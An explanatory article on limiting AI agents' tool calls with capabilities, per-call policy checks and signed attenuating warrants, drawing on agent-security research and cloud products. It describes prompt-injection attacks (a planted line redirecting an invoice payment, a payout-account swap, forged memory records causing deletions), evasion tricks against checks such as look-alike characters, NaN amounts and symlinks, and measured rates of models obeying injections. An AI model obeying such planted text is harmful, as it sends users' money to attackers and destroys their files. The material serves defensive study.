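# Limiting AI agents' tool calls with capabilities and signed warrants

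## Tool calls, prompt injection and the idea of a capability

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model may request to read an email, run a command or send money. Each request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments such as a file name, an amount or an account number. Agents also read text written by strangers, and that text can steer the calls. One family of defenses, which researchers developed mainly in 2025 and 2026, leaves the model unchanged and puts a check between it and its tools. Code compares each call with a permission set beforehand and blocks any call outside that permission. These permissions are called capabilities, a term from 1960s operating-system research. A warrant is a capability written as a signed token that lists the allowed tools, limits on their arguments and an expiry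 time.

### One turn of the agent loop

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a coding agent as a model, a set of tools and a harness, which is the software that runs the model in a loop. The description fits other agents too. On each turn, the model reads the context, a transcript that holds the instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. It then outputs a proposal, written (t, a), where t is the name of a tool and a is its arguments. The proposal is only text, so it has no effect on the outside world until the harness executes the tool, using whatever credentials the harness has. The harness then appends the result to the context, which the model reads on the next turn.

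Since the harness performs every effect, it is the natural place for a check. The context is a poor place because it mixes trusted and untrusted text. For a coding session, Bouras and colleagues count the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. They count file contents, command output and any configuration file that a project contributor can edit as untrusted. The model receives all of this as text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

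Prompt injection exploits that gap. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types text that overrides the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the instructions sit in third-party data that the agent retrieves. The concern here is indirect injection. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes the attacker as controlling content but not code. The attacker can only write something that the model will later read, and cannot change the harness, the tools or the policy.

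### A payment that a valid login does not stop

Suppose a user has connected an agent to a bank account and asks it to pay a 98-dollar invoice saved as a file. On the first turn, the model proposes to read the file, the harness reads it, and the invoice enters the context. The invoice gives the supplier's account number, but further down an attacker has added a line saying the supplier has changed banks and payment must go to a different account. On the second turn, the model proposes a payment of 98 dollars to the attacker's account, and the harness sends it.

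The bank does check the request, by confirming that the session belongs to the user. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish two steps that this check conflates. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorize is to grant access to something. The login correctly authenticates the user, who is allowed to pay anyone, so the bank has no reason to refuse, even though nobody has checked whether the user wanted this payment.

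Several common safeguards fail because an attacker doesn't need to break any authorization check, only to redirect an agent that already has the authority. A tool's schema, which states what type each argument must have, rejects a malformed account number but accepts the attacker's, which is well formed. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) points out that expiry times and rate limits restrict when and how often a credential works, but do not distinguish a legitimate call from a malicious one within the same limits.

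### The confused deputy

Security researchers had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and a user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", a standing permission to write files in its own directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because of the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

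Hardy considers the obvious fixes, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. A rule against writing to (SYSX)BILL would protect only that file and would have to be amended for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. The general rule for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote it out, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

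Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the person running it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A program in this position is called a confused deputy when it is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The license is an example of ambient authority, which is standing permission that a program can use just by naming a resource.

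In the invoice case the harness is the deputy. It holds the user's authority over the bank account and takes the payee from a model whose context contains text written by an attacker. Bouras and colleagues describe coding agents in the same way: the harness has the user's privileges, and the model chooses the names. Hardy's compiler differs in that it did exactly what the person running it asked, whereas the agent does something its user never asked for. But the loss happens in the same way. Someone with no authority over the money supplies a name to a program that has that authority, and the program applies it to whatever name it receives.

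### Capabilities and access-control lists

Hardy's remedy was to pass capabilities instead of bare names. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing records could not pass one to the compiler, so the compiler would need no rule about which names to refuse.

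The idea was by then two decades old. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in their design for a hypothetical operating system, according to Henry Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures*. Every process in that design has a list of capabilities, the C-list, and each entry names an object and the permitted uses of it, such as reading or writing. A process refers to an object by the position of its entry in the list. When a process creates a subordinate process, the new one starts with an empty list, and the parent can give it only capabilities from the parent's own list. Some agent designs enforce a similar rule cryptographically, with signed chains of warrants. The first computer to use Dennis and Van Horn's operations, a PDP-1 at MIT, kept the list in memory that programs could neither inspect nor alter, so a program could not write itself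 a new permission.

The usual alternative to capabilities is an access-control list, which is kept with the resource and names those who may use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a guard with a list to a store clerk who looks up a customer among those with credit, and a guard that checks capabilities to a lock that opens for anyone with the right key. Their glossary defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket". A system needs machinery to stop people forging tickets or passing them around, and a guard who looks only at tickets may not know who is accountable for an action. They observe that most real systems use both methods. A guard with a list deals with people and hands out temporary tickets, which faster guards accept at later checks. Some agent designs have much the same structure, with a policy check that issues short-lived tokens and a gateway that accepts them.

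People have long disputed whether lists and capabilities really differ. Both can describe the same table of who may do what to which resource, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) presents them as two views of one set of permissions. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call the belief that the two are formally equivalent a myth that hides the benefits of capabilities. They conclude that systems built on access-control lists are open to confused deputies because they rely on ambient authority, and that these systems cannot give a new process only the privileges it needs. In the invoice example, the bank's list records that this user may send money, so the bank would allow a payment to the attacker. The bank would reject that payment if it instead required a capability limited to one payment of at most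 98 dollars to the supplier's account.

The capability in that example protects the user because it is narrow. A capability to "send money from this account" would allow the attack, just as the login did. To make the capability narrow, somebody has to supply the right account number. The user said only "pay this bill", and the supplier's number is in the same untrusted file as the attacker's, so the right number has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the user's saved payees. Other designs address the problem by tracking provenance, a record of where each value came from.

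Two of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. For an agent paying one bill, that rules out a credential that can empty the account. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. A harness violates this principle if it checks payments made through its banking tool but lets the model run arbitrary shell commands that can reach the bank's website. The principle is also a reason to be suspicious of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check, which is roughly what a credential valid for a whole session does. Under a third principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses whatever no rule expressly permits, because a mistake in such a system tends to show up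 quickly as a refusal, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let access through unnoticed.

### Tokens and table entries

Papers on agents use "capability" for two different things. One is an unforgeable token that the caller presents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao issue a signed token for each approved request, and a gateway verifies the signature and the limits before allowing the call. The token in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* is a signed data structure that identifies the agent, the authority that granted the permission, the target resource and the limits on its use. A service that receives the token can check all of these itself.

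In the other usage, a capability is an entry in a table that the harness keeps, and the caller presents nothing. Bouras and colleagues define a capability as a type of effect (read, write or execute) paired with a test that the call's arguments must pass. The entries stay outside the model's context, and the model can neither read nor change them. When a call arrives, the harness looks for an entry that has the call's type of effect and whose test the arguments pass, and it blocks the call if there is none.

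Organizations can pass a signed token to one another, which is useful when the tool belongs to someone else, but the token has to be protected from theft and misuse. A table entry never leaves the harness, so it can't be stolen, but an outside service can't verify it either.

Neither usage fully matches Hardy's idea. His compiler would have used the capability itself to point to a file, whereas a model emits strings, and other code must still check whether each string falls within a permission. Bouras and colleagues make this point about their own system, which they class as a monitor on the host rather than a capability system in the strict sense. *LACUNA* (2026) is closer to Hardy's idea. Its model writes program code, and a capability is a value in the program, such as a file handle, that the code must hold before it can perform the corresponding effect. Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability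 gating" more loosely, to mean only choosing which tools appear on an agent's menu, with no check on what a particular call does.

### What injected text can and cannot change

These designs aim to make permission decisions independent of prompt content. Let A be the set of calls that the permission allows, x the context, including any text the attacker has planted, and M(x) the call that the model proposes in that context. The enforcement point, the component that every tool call must pass, runs the proposal only if M(x) is in A. An attacker who controls part of x may be able to make M(x) almost anything, but if x has no influence on A, every call that runs is in A, whatever x contains. Some designs let A shrink during a task, for instance when a spending budget runs out. The argument still holds, because it requires only that untrusted text can never enlarge A.

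Suppose the operator in the invoice example has stored a set of approved payees. The planted line can change the account in the proposed payment, but it cannot add the attacker to that set. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design in which the model never receives credentials. The model proposes actions, and a separate executor performs side effects only when they are authorized by tokens that the model cannot create.

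The guarantee is only that the agent's calls stay within the set A. Injected text can still determine which call in A the agent makes, so if A includes payments to all the user's saved payees, an attacker can have the 98 dollars sent to the wrong one. The guarantee fails if the attacker's text influences what goes into A. Mellafe Zuvic therefore forbids any policy element that comes from a model's output, at any stage. Bouras and colleagues are less strict. They let a model draft the permissions from the user's request and the names of the project's files, then freeze the permissions before the agent reads the files' contents.

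### AgentDojo and its measures

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools in total. The benchmark pairs every user task (an ordinary request) with every injection task (an attacker's goal) in the same setting, which gives the first version 629 attacked cases. In one banking task, which is close to the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. One of the attacker's goals in that setting is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account.

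| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The number of attacked cases depends on the version. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran version 1.2.2, which has the same 97 user tasks but 949 attacked cases, so percentages from different papers do not always refer to the same test. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed a task and whether the attacker got what they wanted, mostly by inspecting the simulated inbox, bank account and so on after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

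The benchmark has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A defense needs both high utility and a low attack success rate, since an agent that refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

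Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured attack success rates, with no added defense, of 45.63 percent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 33.23 percent for the later GPT-5.4. In the same runs, GPT-4o's utility under attack was 73.61 percent. The two GPT-4o figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the utility figure must include runs in which the attack succeeded, which the original definition of utility under attack would exclude. In at least 19 percent of cases, therefore, the agent did what both the user and the attacker asked, and a user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

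Some studies count attempted attacks instead of completed ones, and the two counts can differ greatly. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted a forbidden call in 99.4 to 100 percent of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. No unauthorized call ran, because a check outside the model refuses any high-risk call that lacks a valid token. That result follows from the check's design, so only the attempt rates describe the models. Mellafe Zuvic's attack success rates also count attempts, so any comparison with AgentDojo's should note this.

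Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a simple limit on tools. Before GPT-4o read any untrusted data, it had to select the tools the task required, and it could use no others. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5 percent, largely because many user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. In 17 percent of the test cases, however, the tools the user's task requires are enough to carry out the attack. The invoice is a case of this kind, since paying the supplier and paying the attacker use the same tool and differ only in the account number.

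## Exposing a tool and authorizing a call: the ScopeGate audit

Limiting tools alone would not stop the invoice attack, so something has to check the account number in each payment. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic looked for this kind of check in three open-source toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools the model sees, but by default none compares the argument values in each call with a policy before running it. Mellafe Zuvic calls this missing step per-call authorization.

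The audit covers public source code at fixed versions, so later releases may differ. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and claims no vulnerability in the toolkits, which by design leave authorization to the application developer. If that developer gives the agent tools with real effects and adds no authorization check, the application becomes a confused deputy.

### One call through a framework

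Suppose a merchant's agent has a tool called `update_payout_account`, which sets the bank account that receives the merchant's revenue. The agent reads an email with planted instructions, and the model outputs a call to this tool with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`.

In LangChain's classic design, a parser turns the model's output into an object that holds the tool's name and input. The dispatcher looks up the name in a table of available tools. If the tool is there, shared code usually checks the shape of the input, for example that the account is a string, and then runs the tool. LangGraph follows the same steps. No code checks the account against the merchant's list of approved accounts before the tool runs. A developer can attach callbacks, which are functions the framework calls as it works, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the call. A developer can also add a step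 in which a person approves each call, but it is not there by default.

LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes it whatever arguments the model supplied. If the name is unknown, the framework returns a not-found message to the model and raises no security alert. The Stripe toolkit has two coarser limits, a list of permitted actions and a restricted key that Stripe enforces. Within those limits, the public code forwards the model's values for the amount, currency, customer and redirect address. Stripe also runs a remote server for agents, which may check more, but Mellafe Zuvic could not inspect its internals.

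To confirm the reading of the code, Mellafe Zuvic built the payout tool in LangChain and connected it to a simulated merchant account. A fixed output took the place of a compromised model, so the test ran the same way every time. LangChain's normal dispatch changed the payout account to the attacker's. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a function that receives each proposed call together with some trusted context and returns either "allow" or "deny". No language model takes part in the decision. The function applies these checks in order:

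1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. This stops misspelled tool names and any tool that the model discovers for itself.
2. Authorization: each argument for which the operator has set a list of permitted values must match one of them.
3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a maximum.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the trusted context must contain an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.
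5. Default deny: only a call that passes every earlier check runs, and any error during checking counts as a refusal.

The attacker's payout call passes the scope check because the merchant wants the agent to have that tool. It fails authorization because the only permitted account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call through ScopeGate, the tool did not run.

The published algorithm checks only the arguments that the operator has restricted and accepts any value the model gives for the others. It applies the money ceiling to each call separately and keeps no running total, so several payments to a permitted account could each stay below the ceiling but together exceed it.

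The protection depends mostly on the list of permitted accounts, so it matters who writes the list. If the model drew it up after reading the merchant's email, the planted text could lead the model to add the attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic bars all model output from the policy, even when a model drafts the policy offline, long before the agent runs, or supplies values at the start of a session or during a later refresh. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation, and ScopeGate must not fetch it over a network connection that the model can reach. Someone therefore has to maintain the list by hand, and the agent can't pay a new supplier until that person adds the supplier's account.

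In return, the reason for a bad call no longer matters. An attacker might have tampered with the model's weights so that a trigger phrase produces the payout call, and such tampering is much harder to detect than an injected email. ScopeGate refuses the call either way, but it doesn't detect the tampering or control what the model writes to the user.

### Tests of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 unauthorized calls designed to evade the checks, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Some calls altered a permitted value with different capitalization, extra spaces, invisible characters or look-alike letters from other alphabets. Others had the wrong data type, a misspelled tool name, a strange amount or no idempotency key.

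An earlier prototype failed one of these tests because it mishandled NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number comes out false. The prototype refused a payment if the amount exceeded the ceiling, so it let NaN through. The corrected version requires the amount to be finite and within the range, so it rejects NaN. The bug was in ScopeGate, not in any of the audited toolkits.

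In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker that could adapt its calls using the reason ScopeGate gave for each refusal. It made 40 attempts. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the two legitimate ones. The other nine attempts were malformed.

These zero counts are weaker evidence than they appear. If the policy permits one account, a correct comparison will always refuse a different one, however persuasive the attack. The tests can therefore only reveal mistakes in the code, and they cover only those that one author and one attacking model thought of. The evidence on usefulness is even weaker. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls from two models, but a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still make no errors in ten calls about one time in eighteen.

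### How often models attempt the call

A companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic measured how often models would make unauthorized calls in the first place. It tested 27 models against injections that presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for large volumes of work, made unauthorized calls at an average rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

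These figures count attempts, as the test harness blocked any real effect. A run counted as a success for the attacker if the model issued the forbidden call or produced a planted test string. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini attempted the forbidden action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and both groups included models far from their group's average. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups.

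GLM-4.7 and Mistral Large made the forbidden call far more often when the injection was disguised as part of the task than when it was crude. The rate rose from 28.3 to 100 percent of runs for GLM-4.7 and from 2.7 to 45.9 percent for Mistral Large. A separate test simulated a payment agent on WhatsApp, with an injection written like an ordinary request from a finance department. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-air each attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten runs, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

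Jun Wen Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* shows how much such rates depend on what the researcher counts. Leong collected 14,294 runs in which models with a file-deletion tool read a planted instruction to clean up. Under the rule fixed in advance, which counted deletions that named the protected directory, the average rate was 1.21 percent. It was 12.9 percent when Leong also counted deletions of a directory above it, and 20.2 percent when any deletion counted. The first version of the study, published in August 2026, gave only the first of these rates. Leong added the other two in an October revision, which includes no code or data.

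Here too, the wording of the planted message affected how often the model obeyed. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a message full of phrases such as "SYSTEM-ROOT", but it obeyed 84 percent of the time when a calm message asked for routine maintenance. An operator who measures a low attempt rate therefore can't assume it will stay low in the next attack.

### A token in the prompt and a token at the runtime

Leong also compared two ways to use a signed permission token with a limited scope and an expiry time. In the first, the system prompt contains the token and an instruction that high-risk tools require it. The model can ignore this instruction. In the second, the tool runtime (the software that executes the call) verifies the token before running any high-risk tool.

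A forged message in the agent's memory made three OpenAI models attempt a forbidden deletion in almost every run, and the runtime blocked every attempt. Each condition had 316 to 450 runs. When the deletion was authorized, it went through in 97.5 to 98.2 percent of runs, so the runtime was not simply blocking all deletions.

The prompt version did no better when the planted instruction came in a properly signed record. A legitimate program can produce such a record if it signs whatever it collects, including text from an attacker. In 100 runs per model, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the deletion every time, and GPT-5-nano did so 62 percent of the time. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, the runtime blocked every attempt because the program that signed the record could not issue tokens. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, the test used an action that the runtime check did not cover,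 and the call reached the tool in 38 and 100 percent of runs, respectively.

Leong then tested the runtime check on a real directory tree with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The runtime issued tokens before the model started work and never showed them to it. Each token permitted deletions only inside one temporary folder. After each run, Leong compared the files on disk with a record made beforehand, so the result did not depend on the check's log.

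| What the planted record asked the agent to delete | Runs | Attempts | Runs with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, when the runtime had issued no token | 150 | 123 | 0 |
| A target outside the permitted folder | 36 | 31 | 0 |
| A path that starts in the folder and climbs out of it | 36 | 21 | 0 |
| A link in the folder that leads outside it | 36 | 34 | 0 |
| A target inside the permitted folder | 42 | 41 | 31 |

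The zeros show that the check worked on arguments that real models produced, including awkward ones. The links are the most informative case, because an earlier version of the check would have allowed all 34 attempts. It compared only the text of the path, and each path looked as if it was inside the folder. The version in use first followed each link to its real location.

A correct check can't stop unwanted deletions that are within the token's scope, as the last row shows. An attacker's text caused such a deletion in 31 of 42 runs, and the runtime had no way to tell these deletions from ones the owner wanted. Legitimate deletions succeeded in 120 of 150 runs, and most of the failures happened because a limit on output length cut off Claude's calls. With a higher limit, legitimate deletions succeeded in 144 runs, but the attacker's deletions inside the folder also rose, to 36 of 42.

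The experiment's check also had gaps. Gemini made three calls to a code-execution tool that was not on the list of privileged tools, though the sandbox ran nothing in response. The file-listing tool accepted any path. Leong describes the experiment as a test of whether the code works correctly and makes no claim about how it would perform against an attacker who adapts.

### What the Model Context Protocol covers

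Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools. MCP's current authorization rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026. They are optional and apply to servers reached over the web. A tool server that runs as a local program gets its credentials from its environment instead.

The rules build on OAuth, the system behind the screen that asks a user to let one application use an account held with another. When the user approves, an authorization server issues a token, which the agent's software then sends with every request. The token carries scopes, which are labels such as `files:read`. If the token lacks a scope that the operation needs, the server receiving the request can refuse it and name the missing scope, and the software can then ask for that scope. The receiving server must also reject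 tokens meant for a different server, and it must not pass the agent's token on to another service.

These rules address theft and misuse of tokens between services. They would not stop the invoice attack, because the agent's token would be genuine and would permit payments. The bank's login did not stop it either.

The protocol does allow stricter checks. A server may base the scopes a request needs on its arguments, so a bank could demand an extra scope for a payment to a new account. The rules don't describe how to do this. In February 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) reported that server developers had no guidance on how to define or manage scopes for tools.

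Another difficulty is that OAuth records the user's approval once, when it grants access, and the agent may act on that approval hundreds of calls later (Dissanayaka, 2026, *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*). A request for an extra scope gives the user another chance to review the agent's access, but someone still has to judge whether the user wants what the agent is asking for.

*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a way for a tool's description to specify which argument values the authorization decision should consider. Suppose an agent acting for Alice calls a tool to look up customer 12345. A gateway or the tool server would take the customer number from the call and Alice's identity from the token, and ask a separate policy service whether Alice may look up that customer. A tool that copies a file would need two decisions,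 one for reading the source and one for writing to the destination. The proposal is a first draft, and it standardizes only the request to the policy service, so someone still has to write the policy.

### Per-call policy in commercial platforms

By December 2026, developers could use a cloud provider's per-call check instead of building their own. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers the most complete one among the platforms described here. Its AgentCore service sends tool calls through a gateway outside the agent, and the gateway checks each call against a set of rules. The rules feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

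Developers can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. As in ScopeGate, the gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. A rule can refer to the user's identity and to the call's arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that lets only a user named John use a refund tool, and only for refunds of 500 dollars or less. The rule printed there is slightly stricter than intended, because it requires an amount below 500 dollars and would refuse a refund of exactly 500.

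*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an AWS analyzer that can catch some of these mistakes. It turns rules into mathematical formulas and can prove that a rule permits everything, permits nothing or conflicts with another rule. It can also show whether an edit makes a policy more permissive. The refund rule has none of those faults, so a person would still have to notice the missing dollar.

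When an agent asks for the list of available tools, the gateway also uses the rules to leave out any tool they would always refuse. AgentCore thus has both the menu of tools that Mellafe Zuvic found in all three toolkits and the check on values that those toolkits lacked.

An administrator can also describe the rules in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into Cedar before the analyzer checks the result. This conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in the policy. An administrator's description is a safer source than an email from a stranger, so the main danger is mistranslation. The analyzer can find contradictions in the translation, but it has no independent record of what the administrator meant.

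A check on arguments also depends on what the tool does with them. One AWS example permits a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status and the order is for at least 50 items. The status comes from the user's login token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity in its call. If the discount tool doesn't compare that quantity with the actual order, injected text could cause the model to enter 50 for an order of two and get the discount. A payee's account number is safer to check, if the tool sends the money to the number the gateway checked.

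Cedar evaluates each call separately, so a limit on each refund does not limit the total. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls, and AgentCore supports it. A rule can cap the number of transfers in a session or block outside messages once the agent has read a patient's records. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a problem that AWS points out. If a rule caps total transfers at 5,000 dollars but adds up only completed ones, three simultaneous transfers of 2,000 dollars will all pass, because none has finished when the gateway checks the others. A rule that adds up requests instead will refuse the third. Cedar's analyzer also cannot analyze rules that refer to earlier calls.

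The limits apply only within a session. The developer's application sets the session identifier, and AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* warns that a new identifier starts a new count. An application that opened a new session for every request would in effect have no such limits. The gateway ties each session to the authenticated caller, but without authentication, everyone who uses the same identifier shares one count.

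For Google Cloud's equivalent, the *IAM Access policies overview* lists the properties of a tool call that the gateway's rules can test. These include the tool's name and whether it is marked as read-only or destructive, but not argument values. A rule could therefore block the payment tool altogether but couldn't limit payments to one supplier. A separate Google service, described in the *Overview* of semantic governance, evaluates each proposed call against rules in ordinary language and against the user's intent. Judging intent requires interpretation, unlike checking a number against a fixed list.

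Microsoft built the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit because MCP does not require a policy check before a call runs. The toolkit checks each call against fixed rules, which developers can write in Cedar or two other formats. As of April 2026, it was still in public preview and could not detect a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls.

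## Warrants that can only be narrowed: the Attenuating Authorization Token

ScopeGate and AgentCore keep their rules in one place, where an operator maintains them. This becomes awkward when several agents share a task. An orchestrator, an agent that plans the work, may hand one step to a second agent, which hands part of it to a third, and the tool the third agent calls may belong to another company. Each agent needs some of the user's authority but rarely all of it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) gives the example of an agent that only needs to check flight availability but holds a token that also lets it buy the ticket and charge a corporate card.

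Niyikiza proposes the Attenuating Authorization Token, a warrant from which the holder can derive a second warrant for the next agent. The second warrant cannot carry more authority than the first. The holder can derive it without contacting the original issuer, and the enforcement point can check the whole series of warrants by itself. Niyikiza also founded Tenuo, a company that develops software based on the same idea.

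The design was submitted in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version, which Niyikiza revised on 15 June, expires on 17 December 2026 unless a new one replaces it. It is an individual draft with no formal standing as a standard. In June 2026, Niyikiza was still asking on the OAuth mailing list whether the IETF's OAuth group considered the problem part of its work.

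### Macaroons, Biscuit and OAuth token exchange

Permissions that a holder can narrow but not widen existed before AI agents. Researchers at Google introduced one kind, the macaroon, in 2014. The issuer of a macaroon has a secret key K and uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short tag that nobody can compute without the key. The first tag is

t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

To add a restriction c₁, such as an earlier expiry time, the holder computes t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁), attaches c₁ to the macaroon and deletes t₀. The next holder can add a restriction c₂ in the same way but can't remove c₁, because that would require t₀, which nobody can work out from t₁. The service that receives the macaroon recomputes the tags in order, starting from K, and accepts the request if the last tag matches and the request meets every restriction.

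The service therefore needs K, and anyone who has K can issue new macaroons. Sharing K may be acceptable inside one company. On the mailing list, Neil Madden asked why agents should not simply use macaroons. Niyikiza replied that the new warrants are meant to cross organizational boundaries, where the enforcement point should not need the issuer's secret. A basic macaroon also works for anyone who obtains a copy.

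Biscuit, a later format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The public key lets anyone verify a signature but not produce one. Holders can still add restrictions offline. Biscuit expresses these restrictions in a variant of Datalog, a logic programming language, so every verifier has to run a logic engine.

OAuth can narrow a token through token exchange, in which an agent sends its token to the authorization server and asks for one with a smaller scope. The server must take part each time, so a task with three handoffs needs three requests and stalls if the server is unavailable. The new token can list the parties that acted earlier, but the tool's owner cannot use that list to prove that the authority narrowed at each step. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, provides a format for detailed permissions but no rule for a holder to derive narrower ones.

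Niyikiza combines parts of all these. The new warrant uses the format from Rich Authorization Requests and public-key signatures like Biscuit's. It uses a short list of limit types that simple code can compare, instead of a general logic language. It also names its holder's public key, so a copy is useless without the matching private key.

### The fields of a warrant

In an example from the March draft, a root warrant allows its holder to read files under `/data/` and search an index. The holder, which we can take to be an orchestrator, derives a child warrant for a second agent that needs only one quarterly report.

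| Field | Meaning | Root warrant | Child warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jti` | Unique identifier | Its own | Its own |
| `iss` | Signer | Address of the root issuer | Fingerprint of the orchestrator's key |
| `iat`, `exp` | Times of issue and expiry | Valid for 60 minutes | Issued 2 minutes later, valid for 30 minutes |
| `cnf` | Holder's public key | The orchestrator's | The second agent's |
| `del_depth` | Handoffs so far | 0 | 1 |
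| `del_max_depth` | Most handoffs allowed | 3 | 3 |
| `par_hash` | Hash of the parent warrant | Absent | Hash of the root warrant |
| `authorization_details` | Tools and limits | `read_file` with a path matching `/data/*`; `search_index` without limits | `read_file` with the path `/data/q3-report.pdf` |

Niyikiza left out OAuth's usual field for the user's identity because any agent in the chain could have put anything in it. The chain therefore shows only which keys passed authority to which other keys, so somebody has to keep a separate record of who holds each key.

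The March version also divided warrants into two types. A delegation token let its holder derive further warrants but not call tools, while an execution token allowed both. A child warrant of a different type from its parent had to name a different key. This was meant to prevent a compromised orchestrator from calling tools directly.

This rule required a second key but could not ensure that a second agent held it. An attacker in control of the orchestrator could generate a new pair of keys, derive an execution token for that pair and call the tool. The June version drops the two types and lets any warrant serve both purposes. It recommends but does not require separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools. According to Tenuo's test notes, its software still stops an issuer from granting itself an execution warrant, but lets the holder of an execution warrant derive another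 for itself, since the new one can't be broader.

### Limits on arguments

A warrant can limit each argument of each tool. The June version has nine types of limit, each with a rule for what may replace it in a child warrant.

| Type | What the argument must be | What a child may substitute |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | One given value | The same value |
| `range` | A number within bounds | The same or tighter bounds, or one number within them |
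| `one_of` | An item on a list | The same or a shorter list, or one item from it |
| `not_one_of` | Anything except the items on a list | The same or a longer list of exclusions |
| `contains` | A list that includes certain items | The same or more required items |
| `subset` | A list made up only of allowed items | The same or fewer allowed items |
| `wildcard` | Anything | Any limit |
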